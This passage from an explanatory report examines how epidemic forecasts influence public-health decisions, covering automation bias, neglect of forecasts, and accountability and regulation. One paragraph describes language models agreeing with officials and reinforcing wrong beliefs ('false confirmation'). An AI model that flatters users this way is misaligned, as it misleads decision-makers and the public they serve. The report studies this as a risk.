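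A result showing no clear difference would also be hard to interpret, because the forecast's own effect may be small. Suppose outreach prevents 10% of the deaths in whichever neighbourhoods it covers. Covering the model's list would prevent about 4.4% of the state's deaths, and covering the neighbourhoods with the most past deaths would prevent about 3.6%. The forecast would account for only the difference of 0.8 percentage points, or about three deaths a year in a state with 400. The difference would be larger if staff without the forecast would do worse than picking the neighbourhoods with the most past deaths.

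Detecting an effect this small is practically impossible. To have an 80% chance of detecting even a 1% reduction, a trial would need more than 150,000 deaths in each group. Including non-fatal overdoses gives PROVIDENT more events to count, but still far fewer than that.

The HEALing Communities Study shows how hard it can be to detect an effect on deaths even when communities take action. It tested a programme that used local data, without a forecast, to choose measures such as distributing naloxone and improving access to treatment. Communities carried out 615 of the 806 measures they had chosen. *Multimodal Intervention Does Not Cut Opioid Overdose Deaths* reports 47.2 opioid overdose deaths per 100,000 people in communities with the programme and 51.7 in the others. After adjustment, the rate was 9% lower with the programme, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 24% lower to 9% higher.

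NIDA's *NIH-funded intervention did not impact opioid-related overdose death rates over evaluation period* says that COVID-19 and the spread of fentanyl probably weakened the programme's effect. The finding of no impact on death rates doesn't show that the measures were useless, but it does mean that evidence of action can't be treated as evidence of a better outcome.

### England's decision on Omicron

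Evaluators cannot randomise a national decision about restrictions, so they have to work from documents. In December 2021, as the Omicron coronavirus variant spread, ministers in England decided not to go beyond the Plan B measures already in force, despite some alarming projections.

An options paper in the evidence of the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2023) summarises what the government's modelling group, SPI-M, projected if England kept only Plan B:

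- 600,000 to 2 million infections a day at the peak
- 3,000 to 10,000 hospital admissions a day at the peak
- 600 to 6,000 deaths a day at the peak

The paper also says the models indicated that early, stringent action was necessary for any chance of keeping the wave below the level of January 2021. It lists major uncertainties, including how severe Omicron was and how well vaccines worked against it. The paper is good evidence that the government discussed the projections when considering its options.

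The order of events matters in this kind of tracing. The modelling group's chairs issued a statement dated 19 December (SPI-M-O, 2021) on what officials could and could not infer from new modelling, and the cabinet met the next day. The group's next consensus statement (SPI-M-O, 2021) is dated 22 December, and SAGE, the government's main scientific advisory group, considered it on 23 December. The consensus statement came too late to influence the cabinet meeting, but it could have influenced the decision to hold back over the following days.

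By then the advice itself contained reasons to wait. The 22 December statement said Omicron's severity was extremely difficult to estimate precisely. It also explained that if patients stayed in hospital half as long as with the earlier Delta variant, the same number of admissions would fill about half as many beds.

The same SPI-M-O statement describes University of Warwick scenarios in which England returned to its spring 2021 rules on 28 December or 1 January, for between two weeks and three months. In one scenario, people voluntarily reduced their contacts by half as much as under those rules. The modellers could not predict how people would behave, so they described this scenario as only illustrative. These scenario projections compare possible policies and are not recommendations.

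The decision not to add restrictions therefore doesn't show that ministers ignored the modelling. They may have taken its uncertainty seriously or had other reasons. Reports of parties in Downing Street had caused a public outcry, and the BBC's coverage of the inquiry's findings mentions polling in which almost half of respondents said the reports made them unlikely to follow Christmas restrictions. Ministers have less reason to impose a rule that many people intend to break, whatever the forecast.

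In a later opinion article, *How Britain (narrowly) avoided lockdown last Christmas*, the journalist Fraser Nelson reports that Graham Medley, who chaired the modelling group, told him the modellers had made sure the people they spoke to understood the work. Nelson speculates that some of those people may have known the scenarios left out encouraging data from South Africa. This is a guess, but it raises the question of what ministers heard in person that was not in the published papers.

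Stronger evidence would be a draft decision from before the projections arrived, a later version with changes, and notes linking those changes to the projections. Even then, the projections might have had effects unrelated to restrictions, such as persuading officials to speed up booster vaccinations.

### What the UK inquiry found about modelling

The inquiry's chair, Heather Hallett, published its findings on government decision-making in November 2025 (Hallett, 2025, *Module 2, 2A, 2B, 2C Report*). A summary reposted by East Devon Watch (*Covid Inquiry*, 2025) says there was little evidence that decision-makers in any of the four UK nations received substantive economic modelling. The lack of such modelling made it harder for them to weigh one kind of harm against another. Prime Minister Keir Starmer told Parliament that the inquiry had found a lack of proper economic and social modelling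 (Parallel Parliament, *Thursday 20th November 2025*, 2025).

In terms of the cost-loss rule, ministers had estimates of the loss from a large wave but very little information on the cost of preventing it, so the same projection could support opposite decisions, depending on the costs each minister had in mind. This makes the effect of the modelling harder to trace and suggests that better epidemic models alone would not have fixed the problem.

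The inquiry also criticised the repeated use of "following the science", which gave the public the misleading impression that decisions rested only on advice from SAGE. An evaluator should therefore be wary when a politician says a decision followed a forecast, because this can be a way to share the blame for an unpopular choice. In its March 2026 response, the UK Government acknowledged that the report exposed a failure to turn scientific advice into coherent policy transparently and methodically.

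A forecast's influence is easier to trace when officials have published a plan, because the plan shows what they intended before new information arrived. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 2 Report 'In Brief' summary* says that all four governments delayed planned relaxations of their rules when the Delta variant emerged in 2021, to give the vaccine rollout more time. But the summary credits lessons from earlier lockdowns, so the delay doesn't prove that a particular projection was responsible.

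### Projections for US vaccine advisers

The US Scenario Modeling Hub asks several teams to project an epidemic under the same sets of assumptions, for example with and without a wider vaccine recommendation. These projections suit the advisers who make vaccine recommendations to CDC, because they need to know what a recommendation would achieve.

These advisers vote in public meetings, so their decisions should be easier to trace than a cabinet's. If a slide showed the projections before a vote, the advisers probably saw them. Questions about the projections in the transcript would show that someone considered them. An evaluator would need stronger evidence to argue that the projections changed the recommendation, such as a draft that changed after the presentation or a member citing them to explain a changed vote.

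The advisers also see clinical trials, safety data and cost estimates. If all of these support the same recommendation as the projections, the projections may have made no difference, even if every member found them useful. Without a record that separates the projections' influence from that of the other evidence, the hub's work for the advisers is evidence only that projections reached the decision process.

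### What a health agency can establish

The best of this evidence suggests that showing people a machine-learning warning can change where they look, at least for a while. It doesn't establish that they then act differently or that anyone's health improves. The British documents show that projections were part of an important decision, but not what ministers would have decided without them.

Most agencies would learn more from measuring decisions than from trying to detect changes in deaths. Suppose 50% of hospital managers would add staff in a given situation without a forecast, and 70% would with one. A randomised comparison would need about 93 decisions in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. It would need more if the same managers made several of the decisions, because one person's decisions tend to be similar.

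The agency could also ask each manager to write down a provisional decision before opening the forecast and a final one afterwards. This would reveal changes that leave no other trace, such as a decision not to postpone surgery. It may underestimate the forecast's influence, because people can be reluctant to abandon a plan they have just written down. It therefore works best alongside a comparison group that never sees the forecast. A few weeks later, someone should check whether the extra staff arrived.

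## Preventing over-reliance on forecasts and neglect of them

If a manager writes down a decision before and after opening a forecast, the two versions show whether the forecast changed the plan, but not whether the new plan was better. A manager who sends nurses home because of a faulty forecast would have done better without it, and an accurate warning doesn't help a manager who ignores it.

### Automation bias, selective adherence and rejection

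Automation bias is the tendency to follow automated advice when it is wrong (an error of commission) or to miss a problem because the system raised no alarm (an error of omission).

Suppose a clinic loses its internet connection for three weeks and then sends all its dengue reports at once. The surveillance software treats the backlog as a sudden rise in cases and raises an alarm. A district officer who knows about the backlog but orders spraying anyway makes an error of commission. If a hospital doctor phones about four cases of an unusual pneumonia and the officer does nothing because the dashboard shows no alarm, that is an error of omission, which is especially easy to make if the officer has forgotten that the dashboard covers only dengue.

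A cheap response to every dengue alarm can be the right policy even if 70% of the alarms are false, as in the earlier example, so acting on a false alarm isn't always a mistake. Officials have relied too much on a forecast only if they had, or could easily have got, information that should have changed their decision.

Selective adherence means following automated advice only when it fits what one already believes. A mayor who wants a festival to go ahead might quote this week's forecast of falling cases, then dismiss next week's forecast of a rise as "just a model". Login records would not show this, because the mayor reads both forecasts.

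Some people reject forecasts altogether, often after seeing a conspicuous mistake. Researchers call this algorithm aversion. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020) describes it as preferring human judgement even when clear evidence shows that the algorithm is more accurate. Vietnam's dengue system, for example, correctly predicted the June 2022 peak in only one province. Officials had good reason to trust it less in unusual seasons, but ignoring it in ordinary seasons would be a mistake if it still did better than their own estimates.

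Epidemics create good conditions for automation bias. PSQH's *Understanding of Human Over-Reliance on Technology* attributes this bias in health care partly to people choosing whatever takes the least mental effort, especially when they are busy, and partly to a belief that technology analyses data better than they can. Hub ensembles are also least reliable when trends change quickly, so officials may have the least time to question a forecast when it is most likely to be wrong.

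As a forecasting tool becomes more accurate, its remaining errors can become harder to catch. Zerilli, Goñi and Masetti Placci (2024), in *Automation Bias and Procedural Fairness*, conclude from decades of research that over-reliance on automation seems to get worse as the automation improves, and that it affects experts as much as novices. People who use a forecast that is badly wrong one week in three get regular practice at noticing errors, but they would get almost none if it were wrong one week in fifty.

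### Experiments with public officials

Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc (2023) ran three experiments in the Netherlands. Participants saw a prediction of how well teachers would perform, along with evidence that contradicted it. For some, the prediction came from an algorithm, and for others from a human expert.

In the first two experiments, with 605 and 904 people, participants followed the algorithm no more readily than they followed the expert. The second experiment also varied the teacher's ethnic background. Participants were more willing to accept a prediction of poor performance if the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped minority, whether the prediction came from the algorithm or the expert.

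The third experiment tested 1,345 civil servants and found neither automation bias nor selective adherence. It took place shortly after a national scandal over a discriminatory algorithm used in the childcare-benefits system, which may have made civil servants unusually alert to this kind of bias.

The lack of automation bias in the experiments does not rule out over-reliance on algorithms. The experiments measured whether people deferred more to an algorithm than to a human expert, so participants who over-trusted both equally would have shown no bias.

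Dutch police officers showed selective adherence, meaning that they trusted and followed AI recommendations that matched their own professional judgement. In *‘Just like I thought’*, Selten, Robeer and Grimmelikhuijsen gave 124 officers three invented cases: a burglary, a cash-machine robbery and a stabbing. In each case, officers chose between two locations to help close off the area, and a mock AI system recommended one based on the offender's predicted escape route. Explaining a recommendation had no effect on officers' trust in it. The experiment doesn't show whether officers were wrong to reject recommendations they disagreed with, because the invented cases had no true escape route to check against.

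In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) tested whether experts catch errors by giving them student work with a deliberately inaccurate score, labelled as coming from either a person or an AI system. The experts, who were working teachers in Greece according to PsyPost, could revise the score. When it was too harsh, their revised marks were 22% further from the correct mark under the AI label than under the human one. The label made no clear difference when the score was too lenient.

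The 22% is the difference in teachers' responses to the same wrong advice under two labels, so it doesn't show how many errors they missed. But it is a warning for agencies that count on staff to correct AI forecasts, because the teachers knew the subject well and had been asked to review the score.

Records of real decisions show that people can also neglect predictions. *How do human child welfare workers respond to machine generated risk scores* (Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues, 2026) analysed verbatim transcripts of caseworkers discussing whether to intervene in families. The caseworkers paid attention to very high and very low risk scores but disregarded those in the middle. When they disagreed with a score, they said the algorithm relied too much on past data and did not account for the context. They were unlikely to change a decision to match the score.

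If health officials treat forecasts the same way, they will miss much of the benefit. An official with a cost-loss ratio of 0.2 should prepare at a 30% chance of a surge, but the caseworkers ignored middling numbers like that. This is another reason to agree on a trigger in advance, since officials then know what to do when the probability is middling.

In interviews for *From satisficing to artificing*, Snow also found that frontline officials rarely deferred to their algorithmic tools. Most combined the tool with their own judgement, and the next most common response was to ignore it. People may not admit in an interview, or even notice, that they follow a computer without thinking. Still, neglect may be at least as big a problem as over-reliance among officials who know their area well.

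### What transfers to public health

No published experiment appears to have tested whether health officials follow an incorrect epidemic forecast. Even research on AI in government rarely covers over-reliance. Zerilli and colleagues examined 35 systematic reviews and were surprised to find so little on automation bias, the tendency to trust automated advice too readily.

The PROVIDENT overdose trial comes closest to showing errors of omission, in which people miss a problem because the forecast didn't flag it. In one period, users who could see the flags paid less attention to unflagged neighbourhoods than users who couldn't. This could be an early sign of such errors, but the trial didn't record whether users overlooked a problem they would otherwise have noticed.

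Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt's 2012 review covered 74 studies from health care, aviation and human-computer interaction. According to Ethical Psychology (2026), it found that wrong advice from clinical decision-support systems increased the risk of a wrong decision by 26%. This increase is relative, so if doctors would get 20% of a set of cases wrong without advice, wrong advice would raise that to about 25%.

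The effect probably also occurs in health agencies, because their staff face similar time pressure and use similar software, but the 26% figure probably doesn't apply there. A doctor typically gets advice about one patient and decides within minutes, whereas agency staff get a forecast with a range of outcomes for a whole population, which several people may discuss over a few days and whose errors become clear only weeks later. Discussion gives more people a chance to object, but slow feedback makes it harder to learn when not to trust the forecast.

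There is even less evidence on advice from language models. Marsh (2026), in *Could AI Chatbots influence a Government's Decisions?*, used existing research, requests for official information and small tests of language models to examine the risks of chatbots shaping the thinking of people in government. These methods can show that officials use chatbots and how the answers might mislead them, but not how often officials act on a wrong answer.

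Language models add a risk that a table of quantiles does not have, because they tend to agree with the person asking. An official who asks "Isn't this rise just because of more testing?" may get a fluent argument that it is, even if the data suggest otherwise. McKee, Rosenbacke and Stuckler (2024), in *The power of artificial intelligence for managing pandemics*, call it a "false confirmation" when AI reinforces an incorrect decision. This combines selective adherence with automation bias, since the official gets the answer they wanted and trusts it because it came from a machine. As a simple precaution, officials can ask for the evidence for and against each explanation without saying which one they think is more likely.

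### Measuring over-reliance

Suppose an agency tests a tool that predicts which of 100 districts will have an outbreak next month, and the tool is wrong about 10 of them. One group of officials judges the districts without the tool, and a similar group judges them with it. The table shows how many districts each group gets wrong.

| | Where the tool is wrong (10 districts) | Where the tool is right (90 districts) | All 100 districts |
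|---|---|---|---|
| Officials without the tool | 2 (20%) | 18 (20%) | 20 |
| Officials with the tool | 7 (70%) | 4 (4%) | 11 |
| The tool alone | 10 (100%) | 0 | 10 |

The tool cuts total errors from 20 to 11, so it would seem successful in an evaluation based only on the total. But in the cases where the tool is wrong, officials make more than three times as many errors with it as without it. Officials using the tool also do slightly worse than the tool alone, because they correct three of its mistakes and add four of their own.

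The tool prevents 14 errors and causes five, so it does more harm than good if the errors it causes are, on average, more than 2.8 times as harmful as those it prevents. That could easily happen if the tool tends to fail on new strains, where a missed outbreak is most dangerous, while the errors it prevents are mostly unnecessary inspections.

The benefit also depends on the tool staying accurate. If an abrupt change in the epidemic made it wrong in 30 of 100 districts instead of 10, and officials relied on it as much as before, they would make about 24 errors, compared with 20 without the tool. The tool stops reducing errors once it is wrong in about 24 districts. An agency should recheck the tool's accuracy after a new variant appears or the surveillance data change.

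Recording each official's answer before and after they see the tool's advice measures over-reliance and neglect more directly. Suppose the figures above came from the same officials answering twice, and nobody changed an answer that the tool agreed with. When the tool was wrong, officials switched to the wrong answer in five of the eight cases they had initially answered correctly, an over-reliance rate of 63%. When it was right, they kept four of their 18 initially wrong answers, a neglect rate of 22%.

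An agency needs to count both harmful switches, where people drop a right answer for a wrong one after seeing the forecast, and wrong answers that people leave uncorrected. Making people suspicious of the tool would reduce the first and probably increase the second. If a safeguard cut harmful switches from five to two but raised uncorrected wrong answers from four to 12, total errors would rise by five.

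Huang, Schmacker and Ullrich (2026), in *AI adoption by human experts*, used this kind of design with 372 Danish primary-care doctors. The doctors made decisions about invented cases of urinary infection before and after receiving a diagnostic signal. The signal was equally accurate for everyone, but it was presented to some doctors as an AI prediction and to others as the result of a familiar dipstick test. A health agency could do the same by presenting one forecast to half of its staff as the work of an AI system and to the other half as the work of its own modellers.

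Ten districts with wrong forecasts are too few to estimate the error rate reliably. With seven errors in ten, the 95% range for the true rate is about 35% to 93%. Detecting a rise in errors from 20% to 40% would take about 80 judgements on wrong advice in each group, and more if each person made several. If the tool is wrong in one case out of ten, collecting that many would take about 800 ordinary cases per group.

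An exercise that uses past data and deliberately includes faulty forecasts is much quicker to run. A careful official should be able to notice the faults, such as a forecast based on last month's file, a district counted twice or a week when half of the hospitals sent no data. A forecast that gave a 20% chance of an outbreak that then happened is not suitable, because it was not necessarily wrong.

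### Making people think before they accept the advice

Requiring a person to approve every forecast-based decision is a weak safeguard, even when the law demands it. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024) warn in *AI Safety and Automation Bias* that over-reliance erodes a user's ability to meaningfully control an AI system. In the example above, a person reviewed every district and still let seven of the tool's ten errors through.

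Explaining the advice doesn't reliably solve the problem either. Explanations made no difference to the Dutch police officers, and Selten and colleagues cite one study in which explanations helped people spot an algorithm's mistakes and another in which they persuaded people to follow incorrect recommendations.

Asking officials to record a judgement before they see the forecast is a form of cognitive forcing, which means designing a system so that its users have to think. Zerilli and colleagues report that researchers have proposed it as an alternative to simple explanations, but that people may tend to like a system less the more it forces them to pay attention. Health agency staff might respond by typing in anything that lets them open the forecast.

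The method could also increase neglect of forecasts if people stick to what they wrote. Asking for a probability instead of a decision might help, because moving from 10% to 30% is easier than admitting that a plan was wrong. The agency could then ask for a written reason only when the official's estimate and the forecast fall on opposite sides of the trigger. This would limit the extra work to cases where the disagreement affects the action taken.

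Officials' separate judgement can also be useful. *How Ensembling AI and Public Managers Improves Decision-Making* compared public managers' and an AI system's assessments of 2,000 real job candidates, and found that combining the two may reduce ethnic bias. Forecasters could likewise combine officials' estimates with a model's, but this only makes sense if the officials haven't seen the model's forecast, because otherwise their estimates may already include its errors.

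Some experimental evidence supports showing people a tool's past errors. Zerilli and colleagues describe emerging evidence from simulated trials that warnings about the low accuracy of criminal risk tools may have made judges less likely to over-rely on them. Ethical Psychology reports that the review of 74 studies also lists showing up-to-date confidence levels and giving people information instead of a recommendation as ways that can reduce automation bias.

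A list of errors alone might lead people to reject a useful tool, so the record should also include what the tool got right and how officials did on the same cases. In the example, the dashboard could show that the tool was wrong in 10 of the last 100 districts, while officials working without it were wrong in 20. It could also show where the 10 errors happened. If eight were in districts with late data, staff would know to be most careful when data are late.

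*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* cites research in which making people answerable to others reduced automation bias, and Zerilli and colleagues found a similar pattern in their reviews. The risk is that officials start to protect themselves. If they have to justify every departure from a forecast but never have to justify following one, following it becomes the safer choice for their careers. The agency should ask for reasons in a sample of cases where officials followed the forecast and a sample where they departed from it.

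Evidence on training is mixed. The review of 74 studies says it can help, but Zerilli and colleagues note that over-reliance persists despite often rigorous training. A lecture about automation bias is unlikely to be enough. Having staff practice with wrong advice seems more promising because it shows them which errors they miss, but this has not been tested with epidemic forecasts.

A practice session could use forecasts from 20 past weeks, five of them faulty. Staff would decide what to do each week and then see which forecasts were faulty and what clues were available. Most of the forecasts should be sound, so that staff don't learn to reject them all. Staff will probably be more vigilant in the session than at work, where faults are rarer and nobody has told them to expect any. Slipping an occasional fault into ordinary work would be a more realistic test, but someone would have to be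 ready to stop any resulting action before it affected the public.

### Second models and manual review

An independent second model can expose errors that would otherwise go unnoticed. Suppose two models are each wrong in 10 of 100 districts. If their errors are independent, both will be wrong in only one district on average, so comparing them will expose about nine of the first model's ten errors. If they share five errors, the comparison will expose only five, and the other five will look more trustworthy because the models agree.

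Models in a forecast hub often share errors because they use the same hospital data. If half the hospitals report late, every model may miss the same rise. A model that uses wastewater samples or calls to a health helpline would be a better check than another model that uses the hospital data, even if it were somewhat less accurate overall.

A second model also makes selective adherence easier, because an official can choose whichever forecast supports the existing plan. The agency should decide in advance what to do when the models disagree. For instance, it could require an analyst to phone the three largest hospitals in the district before the next meeting.

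None of this helps if both models overlook the same problem, so someone also has to check data that raised no alarm. This matters more as software increasingly decides what staff see first. *Reducing Alert Fatigue Through AI Ranking* (Joshi, Gormley and colleagues) describes a system in use that ranks health data points so that experts can find possible outbreaks and data errors in large volumes of data. Ranking spares experts from working through every alert, but they may never reach an outbreak that the software ranks near the bottom.

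Under rotating manual review, an analyst examines a few districts each week without seeing the tool's alarms or rankings. If the analyst rotates through 100 districts, ten a week, the chance of reviewing a district during a missed outbreak that lasts four weeks is 40%. This is too low to replace the tool, but over a year the agency could use the reviews to estimate how many outbreaks the tool misses, which it can't do by checking alarms.

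The rotation should cover staff as well as districts. Zerilli and colleagues warn that people gradually lose manual skills when a machine does the work, and an agency will need those skills if the tool breaks down or a new disease makes it useless. No trial seems to have measured how well rotating review works in disease surveillance, so the case for it rests on this reasoning and on experience with automation in other fields.

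Human review can also do harm. Zerilli and colleagues recommend that where a system clearly outperforms people, its operators should be "effectively barred from interfering" with its output. In the example of the 100 districts, barring officials from overruling the tool would reduce errors from 11 to 10, but it would also let through the three errors that officials caught. Most health agencies would do better to let officials overrule a forecast when they know something it leaves out, such as a reporting backlog or a new outbreak in a care home, and to require them to record that reason. The agency can later check whether those decisions were better than the forecast.

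### The European Commission's study of outbreak summaries

Over-reliance can start before anyone makes a forecast, if staff trust an AI summary of what is happening. *AI can improve disease surveillance in Europe, but human oversight remains essential*, published by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre in August 2026, describes exploratory research in which AI helped bring together scattered information on disease outbreaks faster than manual review. The Centre says human oversight remains essential before anyone uses such tools in real surveillance.

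*An Epidemiological Knowledge Graph* (2025), earlier work from the same centre, describes such a system. The software combines several language models to extract information from WHO's Disease Outbreak News, a series of reports on outbreaks around the world. The Joint Research Centre's *The Digital Health Perspectives* covers a wider project, which began in early 2024 and also uses sources such as ProMED, a long-running service that collects reports of unusual outbreaks.

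The main reason for human checks is that a summary produced quickly can still be wrong. A system might confuse suspected cases with confirmed ones, or count the same outbreak twice because two reports spell the town's name differently. These errors can then enter a forecast as data. Combining several language models should remove some errors, but the models may all misread an ambiguous sentence in the same way.

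A reviewer who compares each statement in an AI summary with its source can find false statements, but not an outbreak that the summary left out. To find omissions, someone has to read a sample of the original reports and list the important events before opening the summary. If reading every report takes a team 20 hours a week, reading a random tenth takes two, so the team still keeps most of the time the AI saved.

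### Training for field epidemiologists

Many of the people who would do these checks already use AI, mostly without training. CIDRAP's *Adoption of artificial intelligence outpaces training in field epidemiology programs* reports on a 2026 survey of 105 people in training programmes for field epidemiologists, who investigate outbreaks. A team at the Public Health Agency of Canada led the study. Of the respondents, 66% used AI at work, but only one in five had any training in it.

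| Programme | Respondents who used AI |
|---|---|
| Europe | 32 of 36 (89%) |
| United States | 30 of 56 (54%) |
| Canada | 7 of 13 (54%) |

Among the users, 30% used AI every day and 42% every week. Only 4% felt uncomfortable with it. A quarter had ethical concerns, including privacy, bias and over-reliance. People who feel comfortable with AI may still miss its wrong answers, and the survey did not test whether users could spot them.

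Respondents mostly used AI for programming. Of those who used it, 91% had it find errors in their code and 75% had it write code. Mistakes in code can be harder to notice than bad advice from a chatbot about whether to close schools. For example, a program that drops every record with a missing age could run without errors and still undercount cases at clinics with the least complete records. Training should include running AI-written code on a small set of records for which staff already know the right answer.

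The survey is small, and its respondents were still in training, so it provides little evidence about senior officials. The respondents asked for instruction in using AI for coding, data analysis, scientific writing, charts and outbreak detection.

A new surveillance system is a good opportunity to provide that training and measure over-reliance. Nine European countries will pilot Epi+, a multilingual platform for detecting and assessing health threats, in 2027. According to ECDC's *Preparations continue for rollout of new public health surveillance platform* (2026), 40 national epidemiologists and technical experts trained for it in Rome in November. Before the launch, each country could give its staff a set of past outbreak reports and record which threats they find and how long it takes. A year later, it could repeat the exercise with similar reports and the platform switched off for half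 of the staff. This would show whether the platform helps and whether people have become worse at working without it.

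## Assigning responsibility for decisions informed by forecasts

Training and independent checks will catch some bad forecasts but miss others, and patients, journalists or a court may then ask who was responsible. Those responsible could include the organisation that supplied the data, the modeller, the vendor that sold the software, the health agency or an elected leader.

Elected leaders are involved in these decisions because some actions require their legal powers. Elizabeth Campbell (2026), in *Integrating AI Into Governmental Public Health Decision Making*, notes that US governors can declare an emergency, which lets them redirect money or suspend laws that hinder the response. The person with the most power to act on a forecast may therefore have little training in interpreting forecasts.

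### A missed surge

Hospitals in the region from the earlier sections can admit 1,500 respiratory patients a week. The region's operations director postpones non-urgent surgery when the forecast gives at least a 20% chance that more than 1,500 will need a bed. Suppose that on Wednesday 6 January the forecast gives a 12% chance for the week after next, so surgery goes ahead. In that week 1,700 patients need a bed, and 200 of them can't get one.

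An inquiry finds that hospitals in the east of the region had just changed their record systems. These hospitals normally take a third of the region's patients, and half of their records never arrived. The missing records lowered the median forecast from 1,300 admissions to about 1,080. With complete data and the same spread as in the earlier example, the chance of exceeding capacity would have been about 30%, well above the trigger.

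| Party | What it knew | What it could have done |
|---|---|---|
| Data supplier | Half of the eastern records were missing, according to its own log | Send a warning with the file |
| Modeller | The program counts missing records as zero admissions | Make the program stop when a hospital's data are incomplete |
| Vendor | It had removed the figure for missing data from the main screen to make the screen simpler | Put the figure beside the forecast |
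| Agency | An analyst had heard from two eastern hospitals that their wards were filling up | Let the analyst take this to the director, and allow exceptions to the trigger |
| Health minister | The agency had asked in October for money to check the data by phone, and the minister refused | Pay for the checks |

Each party can give an honest account in which someone else was at fault. The supplier delivered the file on time, the modeller described the problem in the manual, the vendor met its contract, the agency followed its trigger and the minister relied on official advice. Asking whose failure caused the harm doesn't settle who is responsible, because acting differently at almost any of these steps would probably have prevented it.

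Comparing what each party knew with what it could have done is a more useful way to assign responsibility. On that basis, the agency has the most to answer for. It alone had both the forecast and the hospitals' phone calls, and it had written a trigger with no exception for missing data. The supplier could have sent a warning with little effort. The minister should answer for refusing to pay for the checks, but not for the forecast itself. The analyst would be the easiest person to blame, but had no authority to overrule the trigger.

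The forecast's failure also doesn't account for all of the harm. If postponing surgery would have made room for 150 patients, another 50 would have gone without a bed anyway.

If the data had been complete and the forecast had still given 12%, the surge would not be evidence that anyone had made a mistake. Events with a 12% chance happen about one time in eight. An inquiry should judge the decision by what people knew, or could easily have found out, that Wednesday.

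The Ethox Centre, a bioethics group at the University of Oxford, warns that AI models that give no clear explanation for their outputs make it harder to hold anyone accountable. That is true of some failures, but anyone who opened the data file could have found the cause of this one, no matter how opaque the model was.

### What the EU AI Act requires

The AI Act sets its strictest requirements for "high-risk" systems. According to the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), a system can be high-risk because of the product it belongs to, such as a medical device that needs outside assessment, or because its use is listed in Annex III.

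The EU AI Act's list of high-risk systems, reproduced in full in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Annex III*, does not include population-level disease forecasting, such as predicting a region's hospital admissions. The closest entries are systems that decide who is eligible for healthcare, dispatch emergency services, triage emergency patients, or assess the health risk posed by a person entering a country.

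Medical-device rules probably don't apply either. One criterion in a European Commission flowchart for classifying software is whether the software acts for the benefit of individual patients, and OpenRegulatory's *MDCG 2019-11* explains that software that only aggregates data for population-level research is usually not a medical device.

A forecasting system's risk category could change if the system also recommends or triggers action. The European Commission's *Essential Services*, a page of draft examples, excludes systems that model possible wildfire spread from the high-risk category. It classes a wildfire system as high-risk if the system also dispatches emergency services or clearly recommends where to send staff, even when people make the final decision.

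By the same reasoning, a chart of expected admissions during an epidemic would not be high-risk, but software that used the forecast to assign ambulance crews to waiting locations might be. This is only an analogy, and the guidelines are not binding. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard says that only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, although national regulators are expected to follow the Commission's approach.

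The European Commission's *Article 14* requires human oversight of high-risk systems. Providers must design these systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, interpret their output, overrule them and stop them. Providers must also enable those people to stay aware of the risk of automation bias, which the Act mentions by name. A separate article requires the organisation using the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

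The legal analysis *Automation bias in the AI Act* argues that this division of duties focuses on providers without adequately addressing how design and context cause automation bias, and that the duty to enable awareness of the bias will be hard to enforce. A vendor might try to meet that duty with a warning on the login screen, which would do little for an analyst with 40 alerts to read before noon.

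None of these oversight duties applies yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which took effect in July, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses listed in Annex III and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. High-risk systems in use by those dates are generally exempt until someone significantly changes their design, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such a change.

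Every organisation that uses AI at work must already take measures to support its staff's AI literacy, even if it uses AI only for forecasts that are not high-risk. Until July, organisations had a stricter duty to ensure a sufficient level of literacy.

### US rules and WHO guidance

US federal agencies must follow *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), a memorandum from the White House Office of Management and Budget. It applies to CDC but not to state or local health departments. Its main requirements are for "high-impact" AI, meaning AI whose output is a principal basis for a decision that significantly affects human health and safety, among other things.

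The memorandum's list of uses that agencies must presume to be high-impact includes diagnosing patients but not disease forecasting. Whether a forecast is high-impact therefore depends on how the agency uses it. The forecast may not be a principal basis for a decision if officials weigh it alongside hospital reports and laboratory results, but it probably is if it automatically triggers the release of supplies when it crosses a threshold. Requiring a person to approve the release would not by itself take the system out of the high-impact category.

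The automatic triggers that make forecasts most useful may also bring them under the strictest rules in both the EU and the United States. When an agency writes a trigger, it should check whether those rules apply.

For high-impact AI, an agency must:

- test the system before using it
- assess its likely impact in writing
- monitor its performance
- train the people who operate it
- provide suitable human oversight
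- offer a review or appeal to people it affects, where appropriate
- give users and the public a way to comment, where appropriate

Someone in the agency who did not work on the system must review the impact assessment, and the person who accepts the risk must sign it. The signature makes it much harder to obscure who is responsible. The agency must stop using any system that doesn't meet these requirements.

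The memorandum makes exceptions for small pilots, most research and cases where a senior official grants a waiver. It also creates no rights for the public, so a patient who couldn't get a bed could not sue under it.

The US Department of Health and Human Services' *Compliance Plan for OMB Memorandum M-25-21* (2025) committed every division, including CDC, to apply the memorandum's requirements to high-impact AI by 3 April 2026 or switch off the tools that did not meet them.

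State rules on government use of AI vary. Campbell counts more than 150 state bills on the subject in 2024 and formal guidance in at least 30 states. Maryland, for example, requires each unit of state government to list and assess its high-risk AI systems. Some of these rules may not last, because a December 2025 presidential order allows the federal government to challenge state AI laws and withhold funding.

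WHO's guidance is only advice. *Ethics and governance of artificial intelligence for health*, which it published in 2021, sets out six principles:

- protect people's autonomy
- promote well-being, safety and the public interest
- make systems transparent and understandable
- ensure that someone is responsible and accountable
- include everyone fairly
- keep systems responsive and sustainable

Its most relevant suggestion for the missed surge is that everyone who develops or deploys a system should share responsibility for the harm it causes, so that no party gains by blaming another. It also recommends finding ways to compensate or otherwise help the people harmed. Shared responsibility is a sensible basis for compensation, but it doesn't help an analyst work out who should have made the phone call.

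| Who uses the forecast | AI rules that bind it in December 2026 | Advice |
|---|---|---|
| Health agency in an EU country | Support staff's AI literacy | The Commission's draft guidelines, WHO guidance |
| CDC | OMB's requirements, if the forecast is high-impact | WHO guidance |
| US state health department | State law, if there is any on the subject | OMB's requirements as a model, WHO guidance |

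### The dispute over human oversight

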